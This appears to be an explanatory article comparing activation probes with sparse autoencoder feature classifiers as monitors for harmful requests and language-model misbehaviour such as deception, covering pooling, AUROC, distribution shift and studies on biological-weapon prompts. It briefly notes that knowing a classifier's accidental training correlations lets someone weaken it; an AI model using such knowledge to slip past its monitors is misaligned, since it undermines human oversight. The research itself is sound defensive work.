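# Activation probes that outperform sparse autoencoder feature classifiers in detecting misbehaviour by language models

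## What activation probes and SAE feature classifiers are

An activation probe is a small classifier that takes the numbers a language model computes while it processes a text and estimates from them whether the text has some property, for example that a user wants help building a weapon or that the model's own answer is false. Probes are attractive as monitors because they need little extra computation. A second language model that checks the text has to process all of it again. Tillman and Mossing point out in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring* (2025) that a probe, by contrast, can use numbers the first model had to compute anyway.

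People can't read meaning from those numbers directly. Since about 2023, researchers have been able to use a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to convert them into a short list of active "features", many of which have a recognisable subject, such as legal terms or apostrophes. A classifier can use these features instead of the raw numbers, and for a while this seemed to be the better approach. Researchers have since built various probes to try to outperform these classifiers.

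### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers). The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, has 96. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) describe this process as a running sum, in which each layer computes something from the current vector and adds the result back to it. They call this sum the residual stream. In what follows, "activation" nearly always means the value of the residual stream for one token at one layer. In GPT-2, an early and small OpenAI model, that value consists of 768 numbers. Part of each layer also copies information from earlier tokens to later ones, so the activation at the last token of a request can contain some information about everything before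 it.

Elhage and colleagues note that the residual stream has no privileged basis, so if you rotated all its vectors, along with the matrices that read and write them, the model would behave exactly as before. There is therefore little reason to expect the 412th number of an activation to mean anything by itself. The meaningful unit is a direction, which is a particular weighted mixture of many of the numbers.

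### Logistic regression on an activation

The simplest raw-activation probe looks for one such direction by logistic regression. For an activation x it computes

p = σ(w · x + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here w is a list of weights, one for each number in x, and w · x multiplies each number by its weight and adds up the products. The constant b shifts the total, and σ maps the result to a number between 0 and 1, so that p estimates the probability that the text is, for example, harmful. To train the probe, a researcher collects labelled texts, runs the model on them, saves the activations, and adjusts w and b until p is high for the harmful texts and low for the others.

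A classifier with hundreds or thousands of weights, trained on perhaps as few labelled texts, can easily fit coincidences in the training data. The usual remedy is regularisation, a penalty on large weights. An L2 penalty is based on the sum of the squared weights and keeps all of them small. An L1 penalty is based on the sum of their absolute values and tends to push many weights to exactly zero. Researchers commonly use L2 for raw activations, where every number may contribute a little, and L1 for SAE features, where they hope a few features will be enough.

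### How a sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation

SAEs were developed because individual neurons are hard to interpret. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) notes that a neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A suspected cause is superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. The overlap would be tolerable because only a few concepts are present at any one token. If so, it should be possible to recover the concepts by finding a large dictionary of directions from which any given activation can be rebuilt using only a handful of entries.

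An SAE learns this dictionary without labels, from a great many activations. It has an encoder and a decoder:

f = act(E x + c)

x̂ = D f + d

The encoder matrix E has one row per dictionary entry and gives each entry a provisional score. The function "act" sets most of these scores to zero, leaving f, the list of feature values. The decoder then multiplies each active feature by its direction, a column of D, and adds the results to produce x̂, an approximation of x. The lists c and d are learned constants. The dictionary is much larger than the activation. The GPT-2 SAEs in *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (2026), for example, have about 32,000 features for an activation of 768 numbers. Some papers call an SAE feature a "latent". Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) prefer that word in *Gemma Scope* because it distinguishes the entries an SAE learns from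 the concepts the model may use.

Training minimises the reconstruction error ‖x − x̂‖², the squared distance between the activation and its rebuilt version, while keeping f sparse. SAE designs differ mainly in how they enforce sparsity. Early SAEs used the ReLU function, which replaces negative scores with zero, and added an L1 penalty on the feature values to the training objective. Because this penalty grows with the size of each value, it makes the values of active features too small. TopK drops the penalty and keeps only the K largest scores for each token. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) applied this method to GPT-4. JumpReLU gives each feature its own threshold and sets scores below it to zero.

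*Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) uses a toy case to explain the advantage of a threshold. For illustration, suppose a feature's provisional score is 3 when its concept is present and 0.4 when the concept is absent. ReLU lets the 0.4 through as a false positive. Lowering the constant c by 0.5 removes this false positive but also shrinks the true 3 to 2.5. A JumpReLU with a threshold of 0.5 removes the 0.4 and leaves the 3 unchanged. Its penalty, the L0 penalty, counts active features and ignores their size. Because a count gives no slope for training to follow, *Jumping Ahead* uses an approximate slope near the threshold.

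No SAE design reconstructs the activation perfectly. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations with the output of a 16-million-feature SAE, the model's predictions became only as good as those of a model trained with about 10% of GPT-4's compute. A classifier that uses only the SAE's features cannot use the information the SAE leaves out.

### From features to a classifier

To build the plain SAE feature classifier, the baseline for the later designs, researchers encode the activations with the SAE, pool the feature values over the tokens, select a small number of features and fit a logistic regression with an L1 penalty to them.

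Pooling is necessary because a text has many tokens and the classifier takes one value per feature. Suppose a feature for concealment has the values 0, 0, 1, 3, 5 and 0 on the six tokens of the question "Which poison leaves no trace?" Last-token pooling keeps the final value, 0, while mean pooling gives 1.5 and max pooling gives 5. Last-token pooling relies on the model having gathered the relevant information at the end of the text. In practice it often has, but in this example the feature is inactive on the question mark. Mean pooling dilutes a brief signal in a long text, whereas max pooling catches it but may also catch a single stray spike. Attention probes, which have their own section below, learn how much weight to give each token.

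Max pooling, which takes the largest value of each feature or coordinate across all tokens, suits SAE features better than raw activations. The largest value of a concealment feature measures how strongly concealment appeared anywhere in the text, whereas a single coordinate of a raw activation has no particular meaning for a maximum to capture. Tillman and Mossing found that max pooling helped classifiers on SAE features and hurt those on raw activations. They also found that averaging raw activations, after scaling the vectors to equal length, worked much worse than using the last token alone. A raw-activation probe can still use a maximum sensibly by computing its score at every token and taking the highest.

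For the selection step, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, give a simple rule. For each feature i, compute

gap(i) = | mean of feature i over positive texts − mean of feature i over negative texts |

and keep the k features with the largest gaps. They used k = 16 for classifiers that a person could still read through and k = 128 for better performance. Tillman and Mossing, with a dictionary of 512,000 features for OpenAI's GPT-4o, pooled first, selected afterwards, and settled on 1,000. The exact figure made little difference, and with plenty of training data 10 features were enough to compete at detecting harassment.

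An invented example with three features and four texts shows the whole procedure. The values are already max-pooled.

| Text | Label | Concealment | Locks | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How do I pick my neighbour's lock unnoticed? | harmful | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Which poison leaves no trace? | harmful | 5 | 0 | 2 |
| How do I oil a stiff lock? | harmless | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| Where can I hide a birthday present? | harmless | 1 | 0 | 2 |
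| Gap between the class means | | 3.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

With k = 2, the rule keeps the concealment and locks features and discards the questions feature. Suppose the L1 penalty then drives the weight for locks to zero, and the fitted classifier is p = σ(2 × concealment − 4). The four texts receive probabilities of 0.88, 0.998, 0.02 and 0.12. The separation is clean but fragile, because a harmless text about planning a surprise party might well score 4 on concealment, and the classifier would then give it a 0.98 probability of being harmful.

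### Why SAE features were expected to help, and what they cost

Researchers hoped this construction would have two advantages. If the dictionary contains entries for the concepts the model uses, a classifier can start from those entries and needs fewer labelled examples to find the right one. A classifier that may use only a few entries also has less room to pick up accidental patterns in the training data. In research notes published by Google DeepMind's interpretability team in 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues write that they expected SAE classifiers to cope well with unfamiliar data for this second reason, but that they have since become less sure of the argument.

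The descriptions of SAE features may be wrong, and the dictionary may lack some concepts. A language model usually writes each description after looking at texts on which the feature is active. Cunningham and colleagues scored such descriptions by how well they predicted the feature's values on other texts. SAE features scored better on average than neurons or several other kinds of direction, though the advantage almost vanished in the last layer. Some individual scores were poor, and "legal terms and court case references" reached a correlation of only 0.19. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that picked out places in Italy almost perfectly but was described as "names of researchers and scientific authors". *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) reports a more worrying result. On artificial data whose true features were known beforehand,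 SAEs recovered 9% of those features. Artificial data may be a harsh test or a lenient one, but the result makes it risky to assume that the dictionary contains the concept a monitor needs.

An SAE classifier can learn accidental patterns in its training data, like any other classifier. In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, a preliminary 2024 note from Anthropic, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues trained classifiers to detect dangerous questions about biology. They found that one influential feature responded to instructions about academic formatting, such as word counts and italics, which happened to accompany harmless requests in their synthetic training data. Using readable features did not prevent this mistake, but it made the mistake easy to see.

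Training an SAE's dictionary takes a lot of compute. Gemma Scope, a public collection of more than 400 SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, took over 20% of the compute used to train GPT-3, with each SAE trained on between 4 and 16 billion tokens. Tillman and Mossing trained theirs on 136 billion tokens and then on 7.7 billion more of chat text. An SAE can be reused for any number of classifiers, which spreads the compute across them, but a raw-activation probe doesn't need an SAE.

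Running the encoder is a smaller concern. Fully encoding one token with the GPT-2 dictionary above takes about 25 million multiplications (32,000 × 768), while a logistic regression on the activation takes 768. With ReLU or JumpReLU, one can compute only the selected features. TopK requires computing all of them, because whether a feature stays active depends on the others. Tillman and Mossing replaced TopK with a JumpReLU rule after training.

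### AUROC and false alarms

Most of the comparisons report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of positive examples a classifier catches against the share of negative ones it wrongly flags, at every threshold. The area equals the probability that a random positive example scores above a random negative one, with ties counted as half. The invented example has four pairs of a harmful and a harmless text. The concealment feature alone ranks all four correctly, so its AUROC is 1. The questions feature ties on all four and gets 0.5, the level of chance. The locks feature ranks one pair correctly and ties on another, which gives 0.375.

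AUROC is convenient because it doesn't require choosing a threshold, but a working monitor needs one that keeps false alarms rare. Suppose a service receives 1 million harmless requests and 100 harmful ones a day. At a false-positive rate (FPR) of 1%, the monitor flags 10,000 harmless requests. Even if it catches 90 of the harmful ones, fewer than 1% of its alarms are real. Cascades reduce this problem by sending flagged requests to a more compute-intensive classifier, but false alarms still use that extra compute.

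Two classifiers with the same AUROC can perform very differently at low FPRs. One might score 90% of harmful requests above every harmless one and the remaining 10% below them all. Another might score every harmful request above 90% of the harmless ones but below the top 10%. Both have an AUROC of 0.90, but at an FPR of 1%, the first catches 90% of the harmful requests and the second catches none. Small test sets also make performance at low FPRs hard to measure. Tillman and Mossing's test for harassment had 373 negative examples, so a single false alarm meant an FPR of about 0.27%, or 2,700 false alarms a day for the imagined service.

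### Misuse and misbehaviour

A monitor may look for misuse, in which a user tries to do harm, for instance by asking for a recipe for a poison, or for model misbehaviour, in which the model itself deceives, cheats or acts against its instructions. An expert can usually label misuse by reading the request. The text may not be enough to label misbehaviour, since the same false sentence can be a lie or an honest error, so researchers often have to set up situations in which they know what the model was doing.

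Most direct comparisons between SAE classifiers and other probes concern misuse or topics unrelated to safety. Bricken and colleagues used questions about biological weapons, Smith and colleagues used disguised harmful requests, and Tillman and Mossing used passages containing harassment or violence. Tillman and Mossing also tested whether probes could detect when GPT-4o answered factual questions incorrectly. This is closer to misbehaviour, but a model can be wrong without intending to mislead. So far, a probe's better performance at detecting harmful requests is little evidence that it would also be better at detecting a deceitful model.

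### What a fair comparison needs

Both classifiers should use activations from the same layer of the same model, and the choice of layer can favour one of them. Kantamneni and colleagues used layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B because raw-activation probes did best there, which may have slightly favoured those probes. The SAE's training text can also affect the comparison. Smith and colleagues worried that their existing SAEs had not been trained on the model's own chat replies, so they trained further versions on such replies before drawing conclusions. Bricken and colleagues trained their SAEs on extra biology text. That is a legitimate way to build a biology monitor, but it gives the SAE classifier the benefit of subject-matter data that the raw-activation probe never received.

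Raw-activation probes and SAE classifiers should be tuned equally thoroughly, with settings chosen on data separate from the final test. The settings for a raw-activation probe are the strength of the penalty and the type of classifier. An SAE classifier also requires choosing k and the SAE. Kantamneni and colleagues found that less sparse SAEs gave better classifiers, while dictionary size hardly mattered. Neglecting the baseline can make SAE classifiers look better than they are. *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, an informal account of such experiments, reports that promising SAE results kept disappearing once the researchers had looked hard for a strong alternative.

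A fair comparison also has to account for pooling. If the SAE classifier can use the strongest signal from anywhere in the text while the raw-activation probe sees only the last token, the SAE classifier's advantage may come from pooling. Using max pooling over individual coordinates for both does not fix this, for the reason given above. Each needs a pooling method that suits it. The comparison should also count extra computation, since a prompted probe, which reads activations after the model is asked a question about the text, makes the model process additional tokens.

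Finally, some of the test data should differ in kind from the training data. Such distribution shift is constant in deployment, as users write in other languages or invent new jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's refusals). Kantamneni and colleagues illustrate this with a harmless task, detecting the phrase "living room". One SAE feature did this with an AUROC of 0.99 on English text but only 0.64 on French translations, because it responded to the English words and not the French ones.

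## Improving SAE classifiers on prompts about biological weapons

Much of the later work on SAE classifiers responds to an informal note that Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic published in October 2024. Tillman and Mossing cite it as one of the studies they built on, and Kantamneni and colleagues devote a section to why their own experiments failed to replicate its main result. Bricken and colleagues tried several ways to improve a classifier built on SAE features. Their best versions matched raw-activation probes and sometimes beat them slightly, mostly on artificially generated prompts. They presented these as early results, like those shared at a lab meeting, and advised that raw activations may still be the better choice where performance matters most.

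### The prompts and the models

The task was to distinguish harmful prompts about biological weapons from harmless prompts in the same area. Developers already have other defences against harmful requests, such as fine-tuning the model to refuse. Bricken and colleagues hoped that a classifier would fail on different prompts from those defences, so that each could catch prompts the other missed.

The researchers trained the classifiers on synthetic prompts and tested them on several other synthetic sets and one human-written set. They also used held-out synthetic prompts to choose the strength of the penalty, so only the human-written set tests whether the classifiers work on prompts people actually write. The study covers only prompts about biological weapons, and Kantamneni and colleagues could not repeat it on the same prompts because they had no access to them.

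The activations came from the middle-layer residual stream of two language models. One was an 18-layer model that Anthropic had used in an earlier study of how models continue sequences such as numbers and weekdays. The other was Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, whose SAE had 1 million features. The SAE classifiers used an L1 penalty, and the raw-activation probes used an L2 penalty.

### Chat tags and extra biology text

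Chat models usually learn from conversations in which tags mark where the human's and the assistant's turns begin. Bricken and colleagues found that the tags have to be consistent across the text that trained the language model, the text that trained the SAE, and the prompts that train the classifier. Adding missing tags to the classifier's prompts improved the SAE classifier, probably because a language model trained with tags produces unusual activations without them, which the SAE then encodes badly. Consistent tags also mattered for the raw-activation probe, so they give neither method an advantage, but we can learn little about either method from a comparison in which the tags are inconsistent.

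The team next added synthetic text about biological weapons to the SAE's training data. An SAE has a limited number of dictionary entries and tends to use them for whatever is common in its training data, where biological weapons are normally rare. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), some of the same researchers describe looking for features on this subject in Claude 3 Sonnet. Even their largest SAE, with 34 million features, had few on biological weapons. The most relevant ones concerned resources for making dangerous or illegal things in general, including bombs and recreational drugs. After the synthetic text was added, the most important feature for predicting harmful prompts was about modifying pathogens.

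In the classifier study, this oversampling of biology text improved the SAE classifier on every test set except the human-written one. The added text and the prompts on which it helped were all synthetic, so the SAE may have learned something about the style of generated prompts as well as about biology.

Later work supports the idea that a specialised SAE captures more of its subject. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, trained SAEs for two Gemma 2 models on about 195,000 medical questions and answers, and compared them with Gemma Scope SAEs of the same capacity. They measured the fraction of variance explained,

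1 − Var(x − x̂) / Var(x),

which is 1 when the SAE rebuilds every activation perfectly. The medical SAEs scored about 15–20% higher. That is a result about reconstruction, though, and an SAE can rebuild activations better without giving a better classifier. Smith and colleagues provide more direct evidence from their work on harmful requests, where further training of the SAEs on chat data closed only about half the gap to raw-activation probes.

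### Adding what the SAE left out

Oversampling tries to get more information into the features. Bricken and colleagues also tried to recover the information that the features still missed, using the SAE's residual. This residual is the reconstruction error, and has nothing to do with the residual stream beyond the name. The method has four steps:

1. Subtract the SAE's reconstruction from the true activation, which gives r = x − x̂.
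2. Train a logistic regression with an L2 penalty on r alone, and keep the version that does best on the validation data.
3. Use it to compute, for each prompt, a probability of harm, q = σ(u · r + a).
4. Append q to the list of SAE features and train the usual L1-penalised classifier on the longer list, so that p = σ(w · f + vq + b).

Here u and w are lists of weights, v is the single weight on q, and a and b are constants. Appending r itself would add as many uninterpretable numbers as the activation contains. This scheme adds only one, q, and its weight v roughly indicates how much the classifier relies on information outside the dictionary. If the features are sufficient, the L1 penalty can push v to zero.

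Stacking one classifier on another in this way can lead the second to give q too much weight. If q is computed on the same prompts that trained the first classifier, it will look more reliable in training than it is on new prompts. The usual remedy is to compute q for each prompt with a version of the first classifier that was not trained on that prompt.

On Claude 3 Sonnet, with last-token pooling, the SAE features alone did worse than raw activations. Adding q closed the gap but did not put this early hybrid ahead of the raw-activation probe, so anyone interested only in accuracy could have used that probe and skipped the SAE. A separate section covers the later hybrids that Smith and colleagues tested on jailbroken prompts.

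A classifier trained on the residual alone did about as well as one trained on features or on raw activations. This is surprising, because an SAE that had captured the concept of a harmful request should leave little of it in the residual. Bricken and colleagues suggested that this might be due to shrinkage, the tendency of an L1 penalty to make feature values too small. When a feature's value is too small, part of its direction is missing from the reconstruction and stays in the residual.

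Shrinkage alone could leave enough information in the residual for a linear classifier to use. Suppose an SAE reconstructed every activation x perfectly, except that the result was always 80% of the right size. Then x̂ = 0.8x, and the residual r = 0.2x is a smaller copy of the whole activation. A logistic regression on r could reproduce any logistic regression on x by using weights five times as large. Real shrinkage affects some features more than others, but a linear classifier can use a weak signal as long as the noise around it is weaker.

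Bricken and colleagues did not investigate further. Another possible explanation is that the residual in their study contained information about harmful requests that the dictionary never captured. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) studied the errors of TopK and JumpReLU SAEs, which don't use an L1 penalty. The best linear map from the activation to the error vector explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error, depending on the SAE. They report that the map was not mostly undoing shrinkage, and they think these SAEs fail to learn large parts of the activation that have a simple linear structure.

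This doesn't rule out shrinkage in Anthropic's SAEs, which did use an L1 penalty. Engels and colleagues also used general text without labels for harm, so their result doesn't show how much of the error would help a monitor. Training a classifier on only the residuals of a TopK or JumpReLU SAE could test the shrinkage hypothesis. If the classifier still did about as well as the raw-activation probe, the L1 penalty could not be the main reason.

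### Decision trees and an accidental clue in the training data

For some purposes, people may accept a less accurate classifier if they can follow how it reaches its decisions. Bricken and colleagues therefore also trained decision trees, which sort prompts using a series of yes-or-no questions, each about one input. In the invented example from the previous section, a tree with the single question "Is the concealment feature above 2?" would separate the four texts.

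The decision trees were up to five questions deep and did worse than logistic regression, but they were easy to read. A simplified tree, two questions deep, used three features, one of which responded to mentions of contagious or dangerous pathogens. The thresholds were all close to zero, so each question effectively tested whether a feature was active at all.

Decision trees built on SAE features beat trees built on raw activations, as expected if each feature has a single meaning. But this is a weak test of the features, because a tree splits on one coordinate at a time, so raw activations were bound to do badly.

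Readable features also helped the researchers find the accidental link between academic formatting and harmless labels. They looked at the training prompts that activated the features with the most influence on the logistic regression. The formatting feature had a large negative weight, so it pushed the classifier towards "harmless". It was active on 10–15% of the prompts in three of the synthetic sets, and most of those prompts were harmless.

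When Bricken and colleagues removed the feature and retrained the classifier, its performance fell on most of the synthetic sets and stayed about the same on the human-written one. Several synthetic sets evidently shared the same accidental correlation, so learning it improved a classifier's scores on them. Someone who knows of such a correlation can use it to weaken a classifier, including a raw-activation probe trained on the same data.

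Bricken and colleagues thought SAE features were particularly well suited to finding these links, but Kantamneni and colleagues later showed that an ordinary probe can reveal them too. They noticed that an SAE feature with an AUROC of 0.82 for telling AI-written from human-written text responded mainly to punctuation. They traced this to the dataset, where the AI-written texts ended in a full stop more often. They then ran a logistic regression probe over 2.8 million tokens of other text, and it also responded most strongly to punctuation. SAEs are still more practical for this purpose because public tools for describing their features already exist. They can also separate several clues that a single probe would merge into one score.

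### Where max pooling helped

Max pooling allowed the SAE classifiers to outperform raw-activation probes on every synthetic set, rather than only match them. In the 18-layer model, the advantage was small enough that Bricken and colleagues described the two as similar, with the features perhaps slightly stronger.

On the human-written prompts, the order was reversed. Last-token pooling beat max pooling in the 18-layer model, and the raw-activation probe did slightly better than the SAE classifier in Claude 3 Sonnet. Bricken and colleagues were unsure why, but pointed out that max pooling gives the classifier about 100 times as many active features per prompt as last-token pooling, and so many more chances to fit peculiarities of the synthetic data. The formatting feature shows that such peculiarities existed. The human-written set is probably the more relevant test for a working monitor,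 and neither max pooling nor the extra biology text helped on it.

The best result for the SAE features came from synthetic prompts that the researchers had translated into languages such as Korean and Hebrew, or converted into formats such as base64, which encodes data as letters, digits and a few symbols. The SAE classifier reached an AUROC of 0.96 and the raw-activation probe 0.90, a wider gap than on the original prompts. Bricken and colleagues also describe a student's harmless question about recovering from pneumonia. Rewriting the question in texting shorthand changed the raw-activation probe's classification, but the SAE classifier still classified it as harmless.

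By contrast, the "living room" feature failed in French. A classifier with many features can still work in another language if enough of them respond to the subject itself. The SAE used for the 0.96 result was trained on 90% biology data, so the result may depend on having an SAE built for the purpose. It also comes from one set of prompts, all of them synthetic before translation.

The raw-activation baseline is another reason for caution. Bricken and colleagues max-pooled raw activations by taking the maximum of each coordinate separately, so some of the features' advantage on synthetic prompts may come from the pooling. They noted that both of their pooling methods lose information, and suggested attention-based pooling as a possible improvement for features and raw activations.

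## Attention pooling tested on 113 datasets

Kantamneni and colleagues compared SAE classifiers with ordinary probes on 113 datasets covering a range of subjects. The SAE classifiers rarely did better. Max pooling across tokens raised their share of wins to about one dataset in five, but most of that gain disappeared when the ordinary probes could also use every token, through attention-based pooling of raw activations.

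The two lead authors, Subhash and Josh, had hoped for a different result. In an earlier post, they argued that probing might be a practical use for SAEs, and they later added a note that their results had become much more negative. The figures below come from the February 2025 preprint. Kantamneni and colleagues published a version that July at ICML, a machine-learning conference, and its abstract gives the same conclusions.

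### The tasks and the classifiers

Each dataset is built around a yes-or-no question about a text. Some questions are easy, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player. Others are hard, such as whether a newspaper printed a headline on its front page, or whether one sentence follows logically from another. The texts are between 5 and 1,024 tokens long, and each test set contains at least 100 examples, with an average of 1,945.

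The few tasks that resemble misuse detection concern toxic messages in conversations with AI systems, hate speech and offensive language. Several others involve judging whether an action is morally acceptable or whether an answer is true. None of the tasks involves detecting deception or cheating by the model itself. The study is therefore much better evidence about SAE classifiers in general than about monitors for misbehaviour.

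Most of the experiments used Gemma 2 9B, a Google model with 9 billion parameters, and the Gemma Scope SAEs. The team repeated the main ones, apart from those on distribution shift, on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B with TopK SAEs from a public collection called Llama Scope. They compared the plain SAE feature classifier with five methods that use the raw activation at the last token:

- Logistic regression with an L2 penalty.
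- PCA regression, which first reduces the activation to the few directions along which the training examples vary most, and then fits a logistic regression.
- K-nearest neighbours, which labels a text according to the training texts with the most similar activations.
- XGBoost, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees.
- A multilayer perceptron, which is a small neural network, here with one to three hidden layers.

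The probes on SAE features used only logistic regression, but they varied in dictionary size (about 16,000, 131,000 or 1 million features) and in k (16 or 128). Having five methods probably gave raw activations little unfair advantage, because ordinary logistic regression was most often the best of them.

### The quiver of arrows

When researchers try many classifiers on many datasets, some SAE classifier will come first on some test set by luck. Someone building a monitor can't benefit from that luck, because they have to choose a classifier before they see the test results. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore imitated this choice in a procedure they call the "quiver of arrows", in which each available method is an arrow:

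1. Train all five baseline methods, pick the one with the highest AUROC on validation data, and record its AUROC on the test data.
2. Add the SAE classifiers to the list, pick again by validation AUROC, and record the test AUROC of the new choice.
3. Subtract the first test score from the second.

The difference measures how much a practitioner gains from having SAE classifiers available. It can be negative. For example, logistic regression might score 0.86 on the validation data and 0.84 on the test data, while an SAE classifier scores 0.87 and 0.83. The practitioner would then choose the SAE classifier for its higher validation score and lose 0.01 on the test data.

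*Takeaways from our recent work on sae probing* reports that SAE classifiers at first seemed to win on some very noisy datasets, but the researchers later attributed those wins to taking the best test score among several methods. Validation scores could not reliably identify the winning method in advance.

Under standard conditions, with balanced classes and up to 1,024 training examples, the procedure picked an SAE classifier on 14 of the 113 tasks. Average test performance fell slightly as a result. Some of this loss could come from the selection procedure, since each extra candidate could score well in validation by luck. But the best SAE classifier also did worse than the best baseline in a direct comparison.

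### Little data, unbalanced classes and wrong labels

SAE features should help least under standard conditions, because a probe with plenty of clean data can find a good direction without them. The researchers expected them to help more in four harder conditions, where starting from a short list of meaningful features might make up for the information the SAE loses.

The researchers varied the number of training examples from 2 to 1,024 for the first condition, and the share of positive examples from 5% to 95% for the second. Adding SAE classifiers to the quiver gave no meaningful average improvement at any setting. The procedure chose them on as many as 40 datasets, but with very little data this count is almost meaningless, because several methods had perfect validation scores and the researchers broke ties in favour of the SAE classifier.

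In the third condition, label noise, the team randomly flipped up to half of the training labels but kept the test labels correct. The quiver doesn't work here because the validation labels are noisy too, so the team compared a single SAE classifier with logistic regression. The SAE classifier did worse on average.

SAE features look more useful in one case of naturally occurring label errors. CoLA is a dataset of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical, and one SAE feature was active on sentences that looked ungrammatical but were labelled "grammatical", such as "He will can go". The researchers asked three language models to judge 1,000 of the sentences, and the models' majority vote differed from the label on 25% of them. Where they differed, the feature matched the vote more often than a logistic regression probe did. But the feature and the probe had about the same accuracy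 on the whole test set, so the feature presumably made more mistakes on sentences whose labels were right.

### Distribution shift and the "living room" feature

The fourth condition used eight datasets whose test examples differed in kind from the training examples. Two were harder versions of tasks on grammar and logical entailment. In three others, the team changed the language of the text. In the last three, which concerned historical figures, they altered the spelling of names or substituted cartoon characters. Logistic regression usually outperformed the SAE classifier. The comparison slightly favoured logistic regression, because the team chose an SAE with published feature descriptions even though they had found that less sparse SAEs gave better classifiers.

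They then tested whether performance dropped under the shift because the classifier relied on features with only an accidental connection to the task. For three tasks with poor results, Claude 3.5 Sonnet described the top eight features, and OpenAI's o1 ranked the features by relevance. Keeping only the most relevant feature raised AUROC by 0.024 on one task and 0.052 on another, but did not help on the third. These gains were much smaller than the drop caused by the shift, so accidental features were not the main cause.

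The other possibility was that relevant features stopped working on the new data, as the "living room" feature did when its AUROC fell from 0.99 in English to 0.64 in French. The researchers translated the phrase into 15 languages and found that the feature was more active on the English words than on any translation. Its description, "mentions of living rooms or parlors in houses or apartments", doesn't mention this limit, so a person who checked the classifier by reading its feature descriptions would have had no reason to expect it to fail in French. A feature that supposedly responded to laboratory equipment did slightly better in French, at 0.65, and the researchers could not explain why.

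### Why max pooling depends on the choice of coordinates

All the comparisons so far used only the last token. Kantamneni and colleagues argue that the max-pooled baseline in Bricken and colleagues' study was too weak, because it took the maximum of each raw coordinate.

A small example shows how the information can disappear. Suppose activations have only two coordinates and each text has two tokens:

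| | First token | Second token | Maximum of each coordinate | Maximum of ReLU(x₁ − x₂) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful text | (2, −2) | (3, 3) | (3, 3) | 4 |
| Harmless text | (0, 0) | (3, 3) | (3, 3) | 0 |

The first tokens of the harmful and harmless texts differ clearly, but coordinate-wise max pooling gives (3, 3) for both texts because the second token has the larger value in each coordinate. No classifier can separate the texts using these pooled values. An SAE feature that computes ReLU(x₁ − x₂) has the values 4 and 0 on the harmful text and 0 and 0 on the harmless one, so its maximum separates them.

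The difficulty comes from the choice of coordinates. If we rotate the axes by 45 degrees, so that the first coordinate becomes (x₁ − x₂)/√2 and the second (x₁ + x₂)/√2, the harmful tokens become roughly (2.8, 0) and (0, 4.2), and the harmless ones (0, 0) and (0, 4.2). The coordinate-wise maxima are now (2.8, 4.2) and (0, 4.2), which a classifier can easily tell apart. The residual stream has no privileged basis, so whether coordinate-wise max pooling works depends partly on luck. An SAE's features don't depend on the axes in this way, because they are tied to directions the SAE learned from the data.

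Averaging avoids the problem, since the average of x₁ − x₂ is the same whether we subtract before or after averaging. In the example, the averages are (2.5, 0.5) for the harmful text and (1.5, 1.5) for the harmless one, so the differences are 2 and 0. But averaging still dilutes a brief signal in a long text.

### How the attention probe works

The attention probe first combines the coordinates of each activation into a score and then combines the scores of the tokens, with weights that it learns from the labelled data. For a text with activations x₁, x₂ and so on, one per token, it computes

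s = Σₜ aₜ (xₜ · v), where aₜ = exp(xₜ · q) / Σⱼ exp(xⱼ · q).

The vectors q and v each have as many entries as an activation, and training adjusts both. The product xₜ · v is the score of token t, just as in a logistic regression probe. The product xₜ · q determines how much that token counts. The exponential makes this number positive, and dividing by the sum over all tokens makes the weights aₜ add up to 1. Together, these two steps are called a softmax. The final score s is the weighted average of the token scores. AUROC depends only on how the texts rank, so s doesn't need to be converted to a probability.

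In the two-token example, q and v could both be (1, −1). The harmful text then has token scores of 4 and 0, and the softmax gives them weights of 0.98 and 0.02, so s is about 3.9. Both tokens of the harmless text score 0, so s is 0.

If every entry of q is zero, all tokens get the same weight and s is the plain average of their scores. As q grows, the weight concentrates on a few tokens and finally on one. How selective the probe is therefore depends on the training data, and the most heavily weighted token need not have the highest score. Adding q doubles the number of weights to learn, from 3,584 to 7,168 for Gemma 2 9B, which increases the risk of overfitting when labelled texts are scarce. Later monitors use several sets of attention weights, or apply them within short windows of text.

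### How often SAE classifiers won

Kantamneni and colleagues compared the pooling methods on a random sample of their datasets. The text of the preprint gives the size of the sample as 60, but the results table lists 46, and the percentages they report match 1, 9 and 4 datasets out of 46:

- With last-token features, SAE classifiers beat the last-token baseline on 2.2% of the datasets.
- With max-pooled features, they beat the same last-token baseline on 19.6%.
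- When validation scores chose between last-token and pooled versions for both sides, with attention probes as the pooled baseline, SAE classifiers won on 8.7%.

The middle figure compares a classifier that uses the whole text with one that uses a single token, so it provides little evidence about the value of SAE features. The last figure is a fairer comparison, although the fall from 19.6% to 8.7% is a difference of only five datasets.

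The AUROCs below show how much the result varies by task. The SAE columns are for the less sparse of the two SAEs compared, and the bottom row averages all 46 datasets.

| Task | Raw activation, last token | SAE features, last token | SAE features, max pooling | Attention probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 0.722 | 0.674 | 0.788 | 0.812 |
| Place in Manhattan | 0.780 | 0.745 | 0.805 | 0.872 |
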